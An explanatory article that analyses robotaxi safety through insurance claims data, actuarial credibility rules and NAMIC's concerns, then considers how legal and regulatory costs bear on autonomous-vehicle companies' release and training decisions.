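Insurance claims are much more common than large verdicts, and they arrive sooner. In December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study covering 25.3 million driverless miles. They counted liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the insured party for damage or injury. This count largely excludes crashes in which another driver simply ran into the Waymo car.

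The researchers based the human benchmark on more than 500,000 claims from private cars over more than 200 billion miles, and adjusted it to the areas where Waymo operates. They also made a stricter benchmark from recent car models, which are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against recent models |
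|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The comparison with recent car models is a good answer to the claim that robotaxis look safe only because the average human-driven car is old. But the counts are small, so allowing for chance, the reduction against all human drivers could be anywhere from 78% to 95% for property damage and from 72% to 99% for injury. Waymo co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent, although Swiss Re has its own business reasons to want accurate risk estimates.

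When IIHS published its crash comparison in July 2026, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a US trade group, said that insurers still need credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, how large the losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Without that data, insurers cannot price automated miles differently from human-driven ones, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

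"Credible" has a technical meaning in insurance. Under one traditional rule, a record is fully credible once it contains 1,082 claims, enough to estimate the true rate to within 5% with 90% probability. A smaller record of n claims gets only part of the weight:

weight = √(n ÷ 1,082)

Waymo's 9 property claims get a weight of 0.09, and the human rate gets the other 0.91. Waymo had 0.36 property claims per million miles, compared with 3.08 for human drivers, so the blended estimate is:

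(0.09 × 0.36) + (0.91 × 3.08) = 2.84 claims per million miles

An insurer that followed this rule would lower its estimate by only 8%, even though Waymo's claim rate was 88% lower. At that claim rate, Waymo would need to drive about 3 billion miles for its data to reach full credibility, which would take more than 16 years at its pace in the first half of 2026.

NAMIC is right that 11 claims are too few to set an accurate price, but setting a price requires much more data than showing that Waymo has fewer claims than human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 78 property claims, and the chance of 9 or fewer would be practically zero.

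An insurer can't set a price from the number of claims alone. Suppose a policy also covers damage to the robotaxi, whose sensors are expensive. If claims fall by 90% but the average claim costs three times as much, the insurer's costs fall by only 70%. The joint study compared how often people claimed, so it doesn't answer NAMIC's questions about severity and repair costs.

### What a company can learn from the cost

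The consequences a company faces from regulators, courts and newspapers often have little to do with the amount of harm. Waymo lost its freeway service in five areas after incidents that injured nobody. Cruise lost its permits over one serious injury in a crash that a human driver started, while many worse crashes involving driver assistance have had much milder consequences for carmakers. Part of the difference is reasonable, since regulators should act before cars in a construction zone kill somebody. The difference also depends on who was legally responsible and whether anyone had a video.

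A company that learned only from costs would also learn too late. By the time of the Benavides verdict, Tesla had long since replaced the software involved in the crash. The verdict can still influence how Tesla advertises driver assistance, how strictly it monitors owners and when it settles lawsuits, because those practices carry over from one software version to the next.

Costs can also change release decisions. Suppose a company would earn $5 million by releasing new software a month early, but skipping the last month of tests adds a 1% chance of losing its permits. If losing them would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million and the company should wait. If managers believe the added chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 million and they will release the software early. The decision depends on this probability, which managers can't estimate from crash costs because such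 losses are too rare.

Engineers can't train a driving model directly on these costs, because a fine or a verdict doesn't identify which of the model's decisions were bad, and a model that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. In simulated training, the penalty for a crash comes within seconds of the mistake, and the model can try the scene again. For Cruise, the useful information was in the car's log, which showed that the software had misclassified the impact and then pulled the car over. Engineers could correct that by training the software to keep the car where it was, and they would have needed to make the same correction even if the crash had cost the company nothing.
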